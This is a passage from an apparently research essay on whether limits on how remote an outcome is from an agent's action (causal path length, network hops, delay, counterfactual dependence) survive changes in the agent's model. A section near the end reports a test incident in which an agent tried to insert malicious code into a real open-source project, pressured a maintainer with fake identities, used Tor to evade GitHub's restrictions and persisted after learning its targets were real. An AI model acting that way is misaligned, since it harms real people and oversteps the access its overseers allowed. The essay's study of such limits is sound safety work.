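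A partial cluster graph can also leave variables out. An arrow then runs from G to H if a directed path leads from a member of G to a member of H with no variables in between except omitted ones. In Schooltink and Zennaro's example, smoking and air pollution cause tar deposits, which cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. An ordinary cluster graph must include the tar in a group even if nobody can measure it. If the tar is grouped with smoking, for instance, nobody can use the graph to study changes in smoking and pollution independently. A partial cluster graph can omit the tar and have arrows from both smoking and pollution to each illness. It also has a two-headed arrow between the illnesses to show that they share an omitted cause, but two-headed arrows don't count towards path length.

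Under the paper's Lemma 18, the coarse graph has an arrow from group G to group H exactly when some member of G leads to some member of H, either directly or through omitted variables. Lemma 19 extends this to paths. If a directed path in the fine graph connects two variables in different groups, then a directed path connects their groups in the coarse graph. The proof follows the fine path, adding a coarse arrow each time the path reaches a new group.

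### Fewer variables, shorter paths

Schooltink and Zennaro don't discuss how long the paths are, but a bound follows from their proof. Let d be the number of arrows on the shortest fine path from the action to the outcome, and d′ the number on the shortest coarse path. Each coarse arrow in the proof uses up at least one arrow of the fine path, so the coarse path it builds has at most d arrows. The coarse graph may also contain a shorter route. Therefore

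d′ ≤ d

In the server example, dropping the variables for the file and the restart shortens the path to the departing customer from four arrows to two, and no choice of variables to drop or group could lengthen it to five. The bound also applies to outcomes that the agent merges, so the variable "the customers" is no further away than the nearest customer.

If the modeller only drops variables, distances also can't fall very far. Suppose m variables go. Anyone can turn a coarse path back into a fine one by restoring the dropped variables along it. A directed path in a graph without loops never visits a variable twice, so this adds at most m arrows, and

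d − m ≤ d′ ≤ d

A limit of k arrows therefore still includes every outcome it included before the m variables were dropped. An excluded outcome is certain to stay excluded only if it started more than k + m arrows away. With a limit of three arrows and two dropped variables, it must have started at least six arrows away.

The order of outcomes is less reliable. It stayed the same in the server example because all the variables lay on one chain. Suppose instead that one branch leads from the action to a log entry in two arrows, and another leads to a customer in three. If the agent drops both variables between the action and the customer, the customer is one arrow away, which is closer than the log entry at two.

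People often have good reasons to drop variables from a causal model. In *Prespecification of Structure for Optimizing Data Collection and Research Transparency*, Vowels (2022) advises psychologists to identify the variables their question requires before they collect data, and gives an example in which two thirds of the variables can be dropped. The number of arrows between a cause and an effect may therefore depend on practical limits, such as how long a questionnaire participants are willing to complete.

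### A path without an effect

Grouping can also create a path between things that have nothing to do with each other. Let X be the format in which the agent writes its logs, A the size of the log files, B the price on a web page and Y whether a customer buys. The fine graph has two separate arrows:

X → A and B → Y

No path leads from X to Y, so Y is infinitely remote. Now group A and B into one variable, "the state of the website", which records both the log size and the price. The coarse graph is

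X → {A, B} → Y

and the purchase is two arrows from the log format. Changing the format still has no effect on purchases, since it changes only the log size and customers respond only to the price. The two models agree about every intervention on the log format, the whole state of the website or the purchase. The abstraction is exact, but a limit of two arrows would now include purchases in the objective of an agent that can't affect them.

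This also shows why grouping has no lower bound like the one for dropping variables. Suppose the log format did affect purchases, through a separate chain of 50 arrows. Grouping just two variables, A and B, would cut the distance from 50 to 2.

Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026) give a similar case in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*. They study when researchers can work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone, and a false path can make this look impossible when it isn't. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) allows any grouping, even one that creates loops, and treats a coarse graph as representing every fine graph that could have produced it. In some of the paper's examples, a path connects two groups, but none of those fine graphs has a directed path between the variables in question.

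Nykänen and colleagues give a condition that prevents false paths. They call a group *coherent* if every variable with an arrow into the group can reach every variable with an arrow from the group through members of the group alone. The file and the restart in the server chain form a coherent group, but the log size and the price do not. Merging a coherent group creates no loops, and two variables outside the group have a directed path between them in the coarse graph exactly when they have one in the fine graph.

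Coherence also restores a limit on how much grouping can shorten paths, although the paper doesn't derive one. A coarse path through the group uses two arrows, one in and one out. The matching fine path through a group of n variables visits each at most once, so it uses at most n + 1 arrows. Grouping n variables can therefore shorten the distance between outside variables by at most n − 1. A designer who requires the agent to form only coherent groups, and caps their size and number, knows in advance how far path lengths can fall.

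For linear models, a stricter definition of abstraction also rules out false paths. In *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024) consider coarse variables that are weighted sums of fine ones, and require the models to match under every intervention that the sums can translate. They prove that an arrow from G to H then requires every fine variable that counts towards G to lead to some variable that counts towards H. A weighted sum of log size and price is not allowed, because only the price leads to purchases. Whichever fine variable a path reaches in one group must therefore lead to a variable in the next group on the coarse path, so every coarse path has a fine path beneath it.

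### Longer paths after merging values

So far the coarse variables have kept all the values of the fine ones. Merging values can have the opposite effect on distance. Suppose that A is whether the agent sends an edit, B is whether the service restarts, and C is the delay in seconds before a page loads. The edit always causes a restart. A restart adds ten seconds to the delay, and reading the edited file adds one more:

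B = A

C = 10B + A

The equation for C mentions A, so the delay is one arrow from the edit. Now suppose the agent records only whether the delay is at least five seconds. To see what this new variable depends on, we can set A and B separately:

| Edit (A) | Restart (B) | Delay (C) | At least 5 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | yes |

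The last column matches B in every row. Once we know whether the service restarted, the edit makes no further difference, so the arrow from the edit to the delay disappears:

A → B → "at least 5 seconds"

The distance rises from one arrow to two. The abstraction is exact and even constructive, since each coarse variable summarises its own fine variable and the models agree under every intervention on A, B and C. If the limit were one arrow, the agent would stop caring about slow pages because it now described them more coarsely.

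This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, which assumed that the coarse graph keeps every arrow in the partial cluster graph. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that an exact abstraction keeps them all if it merges no values and no effects cancel out. In their example of what can happen otherwise, Y is the product of X, which is 1 or 2, and Z, which is any odd number. If the coarse model records only whether Y is odd or even, Z no longer affects the recorded value, because Y is odd when X is 1 and even when X is 2. The distance from Z to Y then rises from one to infinity.

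Beckers and Halpern define dependence so that one variable depends on another only if changing the second changes the first for some setting of the remaining variables. A modeller therefore can't keep the unnecessary arrow to preserve the old distance. Without a rule like this, anybody could shorten a path by drawing arrows that do nothing.

Effects that cancel out can remove an arrow even if the agent merges no values. Massidda and colleagues give an example with linear equations. For a simpler case on the server, suppose an edit slows a page by 50 milliseconds through one mechanism and speeds it up by 50 through another. A coarse model that omits both mechanisms correctly predicts that the edit has no effect, so it needs no arrow, and the distance again rises to infinity. But an exact cancellation is a coincidence, and most of the theory assumes that it doesn't happen.

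If merging values isn't exact, it can also add arrows. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, describe two insurance companies that offer three plans. The plan alone determines the chance that a claim succeeds, so the approval is two arrows from the company:

company → plan → approval

There are two cheap plans, one with a 0.9 chance of approval and one with 0.1. Among customers with a cheap plan, 80% at the reputable company have the one with the 0.9 chance, compared with 20% at the other company. Merging the two plans into a single value, "cheap", breaks the abstract invariance condition, because they have different effects. The chance of approval on a cheap plan is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the reputable company, and 0.26 at the other. A coarse model that reproduces these figures must have an arrow directly from the company to the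 approval, so the distance falls from two to one.

### Refinement without end

A modeller can drop variables only until the action and the outcome are left, but can add them without limit. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that a modeller can drop variables that nobody intervenes on, and the same result allows such variables to be added. In the short server model, A → L, a modeller can insert a variable M₁ that copies A, another that copies M₁, and so on. With n copies, the customer is n + 1 arrows away and every prediction about A and L is unchanged. For any limit a designer sets on path length, some exact refinement therefore puts the customer beyond it.

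The new variables can describe real stages in a process. A signal from one machine to another passes through cables, switches and buffers, and an engineer could list as many stages as the task required. Time can be divided in the same way. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016) notes that discrete steps can approximate many continuous processes as closely as one likes. An outcome one second away is 1,000 arrows away if each arrow covers one millisecond, but 100 arrows away if each covers ten.

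Longer time steps can also change which outcomes appear more remote. Brain scans, for example, take measurements much less often than neurons fire. *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming* (2025) gives the rule for such cases: a model that includes only every u-th step has an arrow from one variable to another exactly when the fine graph has a directed path of length u from the first to the second. Suppose X sends a pulse to Y, Y passes it to Z one step later, and none of them retains any trace of it. In the fine graph, Y is one arrow from X and Z is two. If we include only every second step, the path from X to Z becomes a single arrow. No path of length two leads from X to Y, so Y appears unreachable from X, although the pulse went through it.

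### One arrow for a long process

An equilibrium model leaves out time altogether. It describes the state in which a system eventually settles, and replaces the whole process of settling with a few equations. Suppose that the delay on a page, y, depends on its value one second earlier and on the load, x:

y(t + 1) = 0.5 y(t) + 0.25 x

With the load held at 40 and a starting delay of zero, the delay goes to 10, 15, 17.5 and so on towards 20. Setting y(t + 1) equal to y(t) gives the value where it settles, y = 0.5x. In the second-by-second model, the delay after 1,000 seconds is 1,000 arrows from the load at the start. In the equilibrium model, it is one arrow from the load.

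Rubenstein and colleagues proved that this kind of replacement is exact for linear processes that settle reliably, as long as outside disturbances stay constant and every intervention holds its variable fixed throughout. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) derives equilibrium equations for continuous processes under a stability assumption. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes the same agreement for processes with random terms, meaning that letting the system settle before the intervention gives the same result as letting it settle afterwards. These results do not cover brief interventions. An agent that raises the load for two seconds can slow a page for a moment, but the equilibrium model cannot represent that temporary change.

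The graph of an equilibrium model may also contain loops. For example, load may affect delay while delay affects load. The second-by-second graph has no loop because each arrow leads to a later time, but the equilibrium graph leaves out time, so the arrows form a loop. One can still count the arrows on the shortest path, but the lower bounds above rely on the graph having no loops.

It isn't always clear which arrows an equilibrium graph should have. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) discusses a bathtub with the tap running. Widening the drain makes water leave faster at first, but the level then falls until the outflow again equals the inflow, so the drain has no effect on the equilibrium outflow. An outcome close to an action in the detailed model can therefore be unreachable from that action in the equilibrium model. According to the paper,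 a graph derived from the equilibrium equations may also correctly show which variables are statistically independent without showing the effects of interventions.

### Weak arrows

Path length counts every arrow equally, however weak its effect. Suppose an action affects an outcome through a chain of ten arrows, and also through a direct arrow that changes the outcome's probability by one in a million. Deleting the direct arrow increases the distance from one to ten, but changes no prediction about the outcome by more than one in a million. A coarse model can therefore have a tiny abstraction error and still change path length by a large amount, so testing that the model is nearly right does not protect a limit stated in arrows.

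An agent that learns its model from data can detect weaker effects as it gets more data, so its graph will probably gain arrows over time. Outcomes would then come within the path-length limit simply because the agent had more evidence. In the extreme case, nearly everything has some tiny direct effect on nearly everything else, so almost every outcome is one arrow away.

A designer could ignore arrows below some minimum strength, but this can hide large effects because weak arrows can add up. Suppose an agent changes a setting on 1,000 machines, and each machine raises the probability of an outage by 0.0005. Together they raise it by 0.5. If the designer ignores every arrow weaker than 0.001, all the paths to the outage disappear and it counts as infinitely remote. Grouping the machines into one variable restores a path, and the outage is then at a distance of two.

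### Weighting arrows by time

Instead of counting arrows, a designer could label each one with the time between the cause and the effect, and add up the labels along the path. This deals with the problem of extra mediators. If A happens at time t_A, the outcome L at t_L and a mediator M at t_M in between, then

(t_M − t_A) + (t_L − t_M) = t_L − t_A

The mediator's time cancels, as it does with any number of mediators. If the customer leaves 30 seconds after the edit, the distance is 30 seconds in both the short and the long server model. Adding or dropping a weak direct arrow doesn't change the distance either, provided some other path remains, because every path between the same two events takes the same total time. The delayed page in the table above keeps its distance when the arrow from the edit disappears.

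The arrows now determine only whether the agent can reach an outcome, and the distance is elapsed time. The false path from the log format to the purchase would therefore still make the purchase look reachable. The designer must still choose one distance for a grouped variable such as "this month's sales", which covers events at many times.

Equilibrium models need a similar decision, since they don't specify how long the system takes to settle. In the example with the page delay, the gap from the final value halves every second. It takes 7 seconds to fall below 1% of its starting size and 10 seconds to fall below 0.1%, and it never reaches zero. Someone would have to pick a tolerance and calculate the settling time from the detailed model before discarding that model.

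Elapsed time may also be the wrong thing to limit. An email can reach another continent in a second or two, while a file on the agent's own machine may not change until a job runs overnight. A time limit is still acceptable if the designer mainly wants to give the agent too little time to gain power, but not if the designer wants to confine the agent's concerns to a particular machine.

### Pathway scores

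Another way to repair path length is to ask how surprising each step is. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, do this in order to judge explanations of unusual events, such as a technical failure. Their pathway is a graph of yes-or-no events that leads to a target event. The person giving the explanation picks some of the events as *root causes*, meaning those that happened because something departed from its normal behaviour. The pathway explanation score is

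score = 1 − log P(all the events | do(root causes)) / log P(target)

where do(root causes) means making all the root causes happen. The score is 1 if the root causes make the whole pathway certain. It is 0 if the pathway remains as improbable as the target was to begin with, and it can be negative.

Their example is a chain of four events in which each can happen only if the one before it does:

B₁ → B₂ → B₃ → B₄

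B₁ has a probability of 10⁻³. B₂ always follows B₁, B₃ follows B₂ with probability 10⁻³, and B₄ follows B₃ with probability 10⁻². The target, B₄, therefore has a probability of 10⁻⁸. If B₁ and B₃ are the root causes, only the last step remains uncertain, with a probability of 10⁻². The score is then 1 − 2/8 = 3/4, and adding B₄ itself to the root causes raises it to 1.

The score can serve as a remoteness measure if the agent's action is the only root cause and outcomes with low scores count as remote. If the action is B₁, the remaining steps have a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the score is 3/8. Unlike path length, the score doesn't change if we leave out B₂, which was certain to follow, or B₃, because B₄ can't happen without it. The score is also the same in the short and long server models. If edits are rare, so that about 2% of customers leave overall, the departing customer's score is 1 −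 log 0.05 / log 0.02, or about 0.23.

The score is less stable when an outcome can happen without the listed mediators. Suppose an action is certain to cause an outage that otherwise happens once in 1,000 days. With no mediators listed, the score is essentially 1. If the signal passes through ten stages, and one of two interchangeable machines handles it at random at each stage, a pathway that names the ten machines has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Its score is just below zero, even though the action is still certain to cause the outage. Haghighat and Janzing's Lemma 3.4 gives the size of this drop, which depends on how likely the listed mediators were, given that the root causes and the target happened.

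One also cannot calculate the score link by link. Haghighat and Janzing construct a chain in which each event explains the next very well but the first explains the last very badly. B₁ has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and leads to B₂ one time in 100. B₂ always causes B₃, but B₃ also happens for unrelated reasons one time in 100. The link from B₁ to B₂ scores 0.9 and the link from B₂ to B₃ scores 1, but the whole pathway scores slightly below zero because making B₁ happen hardly changes the chance of B₃, which was already fairly common.

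The score also depends on how the events are worded. Haghighat and Janzing asked a language model to explain how an imaginary person became homeless. It produced a chain from untreated schizophrenia through job loss, eviction and lack of family support to living on the streets. In separate conversations, the same model estimated the probabilities of the four links at 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and the probability of long-term homelessness at 0.0005. The score was only 0.29, mainly because eviction does little to explain the lack of family support. The researchers suggest rewording the eviction event or drawing an arrow from the illness straight to the loss of support. They also warn that a high score doesn't prove the causal graph is right.

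Haghighat and Janzing define a simpler score that leaves out the mediators and uses the probability of the target alone instead of the probability of the whole pathway. Naming the ten machines would therefore not change it. An exact abstraction preserves this score whenever the target and the action both have counterparts in the coarse model, because the score depends only on how likely the target is with and without the intervention. However, it measures the size of an effect on a logarithmic scale, not the length of a path.

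## Checking spatial and network distance in digital environments

Spatial and network distances come from a map, so a modeller can add or drop causal variables without changing them. But an agent's map can change too, and some distances depend heavily on how the map divides the environment.

Hops, clicks, folder depth and grid cells all count units that somebody chose when describing the environment. A report five folders deep is one click away for an agent that knows a shortcut to it. But people can measure distance in metres and delay (the time a message takes to arrive) without agreeing on a map. An agent may have the wrong figures for these, but describing the environment in more detail doesn't change the actual distance or delay.

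### Distortion

Let d be an outcome's distance on the old map and d′ its distance on the new one. To compare the maps, we look for positive numbers p and q, and a number c of at least zero, such that for every outcome

p·d − c ≤ d′ ≤ q·d + c

The *distortion* consists of a factor, q/p, and the constant c. The factor covers uneven stretching, and the constant covers errors that don't grow with distance, such as rounding. Changing kilometres to miles stretches every distance equally, so the factor is 1 and the constant is zero. The "bounded change" grade defined earlier is the case where p and q are both 1 and c is the bound B. (Geometers call a map with bounds of this kind a quasi-isometric embedding.)

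Anyone who knows p, q and c can convert a limit k on the old distance into a limit on the new one. A new limit of q·k + c keeps every outcome that was within the old limit. It may also let in others, but none with an old distance of more than (q·k + 2c)/p. A designer who would rather lose outcomes than let new ones in can use p·k − c instead. This excludes every outcome that was outside the old limit and keeps every outcome with an old distance of at most (p·k − 2c)/q. If p equals q and c is zero, the two new limits are the same and include exactly the outcomes that the old limit did.

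### A target on a grid

Suppose an agent moves around a grid one cell at a time, across or up but not diagonally. A target 3 cells across and 4 up is 7 steps away. If the agent's map gets finer and each cell is half as wide, the target is 6 cells across and 8 up, or 14 steps away. Every other distance doubles too, so if the agent gave no weight to anything more than 7 steps away, that limit should become 14. If the limit stayed at 7, the agent would stop giving the target any weight.

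Making the grid finer does not bring the step distance closer to the straight-line distance. With cells half as wide, the agent takes 14 steps to cover 7 of the original units. With cells a thousandth as wide, it takes 7,000 steps and still covers 7 units. The straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units on every grid.

On a square grid where the agent moves only along rows and columns, the step distance is between 1 and √2 (about 1.41) times the straight-line distance, depending on direction. Switching measures can therefore change which target is nearer. A target 3 cells across and 4 cells up is 7 steps away but 5 units away in a straight line, while a second target, 6 cells away along a row, is 6 away by both measures. If the designer replaces a straight-line limit of 5 units with 7.07 steps, the new limit includes the second target as well as the first. A limit of 5 steps excludes both.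 The step count also depends on which moves the map allows. If the agent can move diagonally, the first target is only 4 steps away.

Coarsening the grid adds rounding error. If the agent merges its cells into two-by-two blocks, the 7 steps become 3 or 4 blocks, depending on where the block edges fall. Here p and q are both ½ and c is 1. An error of one block hardly matters for a limit of a hundred blocks, but it makes a limit of one block nearly meaningless, since two neighbouring cells may be in the same block or in different ones.

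### Routers and networks

The Internet has at least two widely used maps. One shows routers, the machines that pass messages on. Another shows autonomous systems, which are whole networks, such as an Internet provider's, that each have their own routing policy. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026) reports about 77,900 autonomous systems in January 2026.

People usually count router hops with a program called traceroute. Each packet of data carries a counter that every router reduces by one, and the router where the counter reaches zero sends back an error message. Traceroute sends packets with counters of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lists the routers that reply.

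In January 2020, a monitor in Belgium traced 64,500 routes for the Center for Applied Internet Data Analysis, or CAIDA (2020), and 8,341 of the destinations replied. Their distances were:

| Percentile | 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router hops | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 34 |
| Autonomous systems | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

A limit of 6 networks can't be converted into a limit of 18 routers, even though the number of routers at each percentile is exactly three times the number of networks. The two rows are separate distributions, and the route with the median number of routers need not have the median number of networks. Each network a route crosses has at least one router on that route, so a limit on routers also limits networks. A limit on networks doesn't limit routers, because a route can meet any number of them inside a single network.

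The average ratio of routers to networks also varies. *Disjoint-Path Selection in Internet* (2014) found two to three router hops per autonomous system on routes of 10 to 20 hops. On routes whose destinations did not reply, the Belgian monitor recorded medians of 14 routers and 5 networks, while another CAIDA monitor in the United States recorded medians of 12 and 3.

Even the number of routers on a path depends on who measures it. *Illuminating Router Vendor Diversity Within Providers and Along Network Paths* (2023) analysed 7.3 million traceroutes, and more than 95% of the paths had at most 15 hops. For the Belgian monitor, 15 hops was only the 25th percentile. A limit of 15 hops would therefore include nearly every path in the first dataset but less than half of the replying destinations in the second. The routes started in different places, and the counting rules also differed. The 2023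 analysis left out private and reserved addresses, whereas the path lengths in CAIDA's *Summary statistics for all Archipelago monitors* include any loops in the route.

Counting whole networks isn't much more reliable, because their operators can change the count. When several routes lead to the same place, routers generally choose the one that lists the fewest networks, unless an operator has set another preference. Operators can discourage traffic on a route by repeating their own network's number in the list, which makes the route look longer. A routing report on a mailing list of RIPE, which coordinates Internet addresses in Europe, gave an average path length of 4.7 and a maximum of 57 (RIPE, 2025). One network had repeated its number 53 times. An agent that counted every entry in these lists could overestimate a distance more than tenfold.

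Huston adds that no single view of the routing table is authoritative, since each view depends on the network where it is taken. The average path measured from one fixed point also became shorter during 2025. A limit of five networks would therefore have gradually included more of the Internet, even for an agent whose map stayed equally detailed.

### Tunnels that hide routers

Traceroute can also miss routers. Many operators send traffic through Multiprotocol Label Switching (MPLS) tunnels. The router at the entrance puts a label on each packet, and the routers inside use that label, which has its own counter, to forward the packet. If the entrance router doesn't copy the packet's counter into the label, the packet can't expire inside the tunnel. The routers there then never send traceroute an error message, so the entrance and exit appear to be neighbours.

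Replies can reveal such a tunnel. Huddleston, Luckie and Marder (2025), in *Replication*, describe a case where a router appears to be three hops away, but the counter on its reply has fallen by six. This suggests three hidden routers, although the reply may have taken a longer route back. Follow-up traces can often reveal the hidden routers. The researchers rebuilt a tool for this, presented in *TNT, Watch me Explode* (2019), and applied it to 11.9 million traceroutes. Of these, 61.0% crossed at least one tunnel and 11.0% crossed an invisible one. Invisible tunnels hid 5.7 routers on average, though in 21.4% of cases the tool detected a tunnel without revealing anything inside it. In a like-for-like comparison, the researchers found 20.5% fewer tunnels than in 2019, but the share that were invisible had hardly changed.

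Suppose the route to the customer in the server example crosses an invisible tunnel with six routers inside. An agent that starts using the better tool will count 18 hops to the customer instead of 12. With a limit of 15 hops, the agent's objective no longer includes the customer, although the network hasn't changed. A designer could allow for this with the constant c, but would need to know the largest number of routers that tunnels might hide on any route.

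Cloud computing makes hop counts even less informative. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) reports that traceroutes inside Google Cloud showed no intermediate hops between any source and destination. It also reports that attempts to reveal the tunnels between Google's and Amazon's cloud regions succeeded for fewer than 1% of them. On a map built from such traceroutes, every machine the agent can reach within Google Cloud is one hop away, so a hop limit can't separate near machines from far ones.

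### Hops, delay and kilometres

A single network hop can also cross an ocean. Carisimo, Barford and colleagues (2023), in *A hop away from everywhere*, searched traceroutes for single hops between continents and found 31,452, connecting routers in 146 countries. A tenth of these links joined routers 193 milliseconds apart, in countries separated by more than 12,500 km. Some spanned about 20,000 km, roughly the greatest possible distance between two places on Earth. São Paulo and Tokyo appeared as neighbours, although no undersea cable runs directly between South America and Asia. Operators had joined several physical links so that they looked like one.

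Two machines one hop apart may be in the same rack or thousands of kilometres from each other. The only bound that covers both cases is the size of the planet, so a limit in hops cannot be converted into a useful limit in kilometres. Carisimo and colleagues note that the Internet now has fewer hops between places partly because its links have become longer.

Delay is a better guide to physical distance, but only when it is short. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a message and its reply take at least 1 millisecond for every 100 km between the two machines. Carisimo and colleagues use this to treat 5,700 km as equivalent to a round trip of at least 57 milliseconds. Any machine that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within 1,000 km, whichever map the agent uses. (Radio signals travel faster through air, which raises the figure to 1,500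 km.) But a busy machine in the next room may take 200 milliseconds to reply, so a limit on delay that keeps out distant machines may also exclude nearby ones.

A long delay may also come from the route. *Latency-Aware Inter-domain Routing* (2024) describes a virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud in South Africa that could have either of two kinds of address. Traffic from Brazil to one kind crossed the South Atlantic by a direct cable, with a round trip of 115 milliseconds. Traffic to the other kind took a slower route, because the routing system doesn't compare delays when it chooses a path. If the agent's limit for counting a machine as near falls between the two delays, this machine is near only when the agent uses the address with the faster route.

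With *anycast*, servers in many locations share one address, and the network sends each request to one of them. *Locating and Enumerating Anycast* (2026) measured such addresses from 274 points and found that, on average, 124 were within 12 milliseconds of the target. A machine in a single location could be that close only to points within about 1,200 km. The nearby points were not much closer in hops, averaging 8.40 compared with 9.83 for all the points. If an agent edits a page through a nearby server and the operator copies the change to the others, the delay measures the distance to the server that answered, but the edit may have effects all over the world.

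### An agent that reached a real software project

A causal path can be short even when the physical distance is large. An agent that sends one request to change a record on another continent may be only one or two arrows from the outcome. If a program instead passes data through ten stages on the agent's own machine, the outcome is ten arrows away but physically close.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent's actions had this kind of reach. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve security challenges on simulated networks, and had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project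 and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The route from a British government lab's test to a stranger's software was short, requiring only a search and a submission. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram of it from the institute's technical paper. The agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub for keywords related to its task, found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge, and submitted code. The people it reached included a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who posted a public warning about the code, as Reuters reported in *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona' To Back Itself Up*.

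The agent also used Tor, a network of relays that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Relays add hops to a route without moving its destination. A limit on network distance should therefore measure the shortest available route, because an agent could otherwise take a detour to make an outcome count as beyond the limit.

The institute had not given the agent a remoteness limit, so the incident doesn't show how well one would work. It does suggest that a limit would depend on whose map the agent used. If the limit had been the edge of the simulated network, the real project would have been outside it, but an agent that believed the project was part of the challenge would have placed it inside. Correcting the map might not have helped much. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the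 institute later found the model kept attempting such attacks even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test.

The agent's task was also local, since it only had to find protected information on a simulated network. The real project was useful to the agent for getting that information. Limiting which outcomes count wouldn't have removed this motive, as Soto's objection would predict. The institute's remedy is to use tighter network controls to restrict what the agents can reach, and to require a justification for any internet access.

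## Checking counterfactual dependence and actual causation

Path length and network distance can shift by a step or two when a model changes. Counterfactual dependence has only two values, so any change in its value moves the outcome across the limit. Actual causation also has two values. It covers cases where a backup would have produced the outcome anyway, but small changes to a model flip it much more easily than they flip counterfactual dependence.

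### When dependence carries over

To know whether one customer's departure depended on the edit, we need to know what that customer would do in two situations, only one of which happens. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, call the joint probabilities of such combinations a *counterfactual distribution*. For the original server model, it is:

| | Leaves without the edit | Stays without the edit |
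|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the edit | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Stays with the edit | 0 | 0.95 |

The top row gives the same result as before: 3 in 5 of the departures after the edit, or 0.6, depend on it.

A coarse model with the same four numbers must also give 0.6. More generally, if two models agree at the counterfactual level, any dependence between events that both can describe holds in both or in neither.

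Adding variables is also safe if it doesn't change how the old ones behave. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, calls a larger model a *conservative extension* of a smaller one if setting all but one of the old variables always gives the remaining one the same value in both models. Every statement about the old variables, including what would happen under any intervention on them, is then either true in both models or false in both (Lemma 4.3). "This customer would have stayed if the agent had not sent the edit" is such a statement. A conservative extension that adds the file, the restart and the page may put the customer three arrows further away, but it can't change whether the departure depended on the edit.

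A new model can keep all the information in the old one and still imply different counterfactuals. Halpern discusses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, which he turns into a story about recording two people's political preferences. In one model, Alice reports what Betty prefers and David reports what Edward prefers. The other model replaces Alice's report with a variable for whether Betty and Edward agree. The values in either model can be worked out from those in the other. But if David had reported the opposite preference, Betty's recorded preference would have changed in the second model and not in the first, because the second model holds the agreement fixed. Hall thought this result silly. Halpern replies that it is right for a different story, in which the only source on Betty knows only that she and Edward agree. Comparing the effects of an intervention on David's report would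 reveal the difference between the models.

### One coarse event, many fine versions

A coarse event can usually happen as any of several fine-grained events. Lorenz and Tull note that many low-level interventions can typically achieve the same high-level one. An outcome may therefore depend on the coarse event without depending on which fine-grained event occurred.

Philosophers call this the problem of *proportionality*. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. If the triangle had not been scarlet, it might well have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. If it had not been red, the pigeon would not have pecked. Yablo concluded that the redness is the better candidate for the cause, because it includes everything the pecking required and nothing more.

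Christian List and Peter Menzies made the idea more precise by saying that a cause makes a difference if the effect follows when the cause is present and doesn't follow when it is absent. The redness meets this condition but the scarlet doesn't. The finer event can instead be the one that makes the difference if slightly different versions of the coarse event would have had different effects. James Woodward puts more weight on choosing good variables. On his account, a coarse variable is suitable if every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect, and a good description of a cause captures the whole pattern of how the effect depends on it, without irrelevant detail.

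The same problem can move an outcome across a remoteness limit. Suppose the agent has two versions of an edit, and either one makes the service restart. It sends version 1, but would otherwise have sent version 2. In a coarse model that records only whether the agent sent an edit, the restart depends on sending one. In a finer model that distinguishes the versions, the restart doesn't depend on sending version 1, because version 2 would have had the same result. A limit that counts only outcomes that depend on the agent's action would therefore stop counting the restart when the agent refined its model.

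The difficulty comes from comparing the action with whatever would have replaced it. The standard definition for causal models, set out in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025), requires only that *some* alternative value of the cause would change the outcome. Sending nothing is one alternative to sending version 1, so under this definition the restart depends on the agent's action in both models.

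This rule survives any coarsening that is exact for each background condition, provided both models can describe the outcome. Under such a coarsening, two fine actions with the same coarse description lead to the same coarse outcome. So if a fine alternative changes the outcome, it has a different coarse description, and the corresponding coarse alternative also changes the outcome. The reverse also holds, because every coarse action stands for at least one fine action.

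But a remoteness limit that compares an action with "some alternative" would count too many things as dependent on that action. If an agent could have wiped the server, nearly everything on it depends on the agent's choice not to. A designer can avoid this by comparing every action with a single baseline, such as doing nothing. The argument above still works, as long as both models contain the baseline.

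If the coarsening isn't exact, even the coarse event may lack a definite effect. Suppose "slow" covers pages that take 3 seconds to load and pages that take 30, and a customer will wait 3 seconds but not 30. The page takes 3 seconds and the customer stays. Setting the page to "slow" should change nothing, since it is already slow, but doing so by making it take 30 seconds drives the customer away. This violates *composition*, the principle that forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway makes no difference. Ibeling and Icard suggest that such violations arise when a coarse description omits relevant details. They prove that even a model that violates composition is a constructive abstraction of some more detailed model that satisfies it. A violation in an agent's records is therefore a sign that one of its variables covers versions with different effects.

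### Effects in causal spaces

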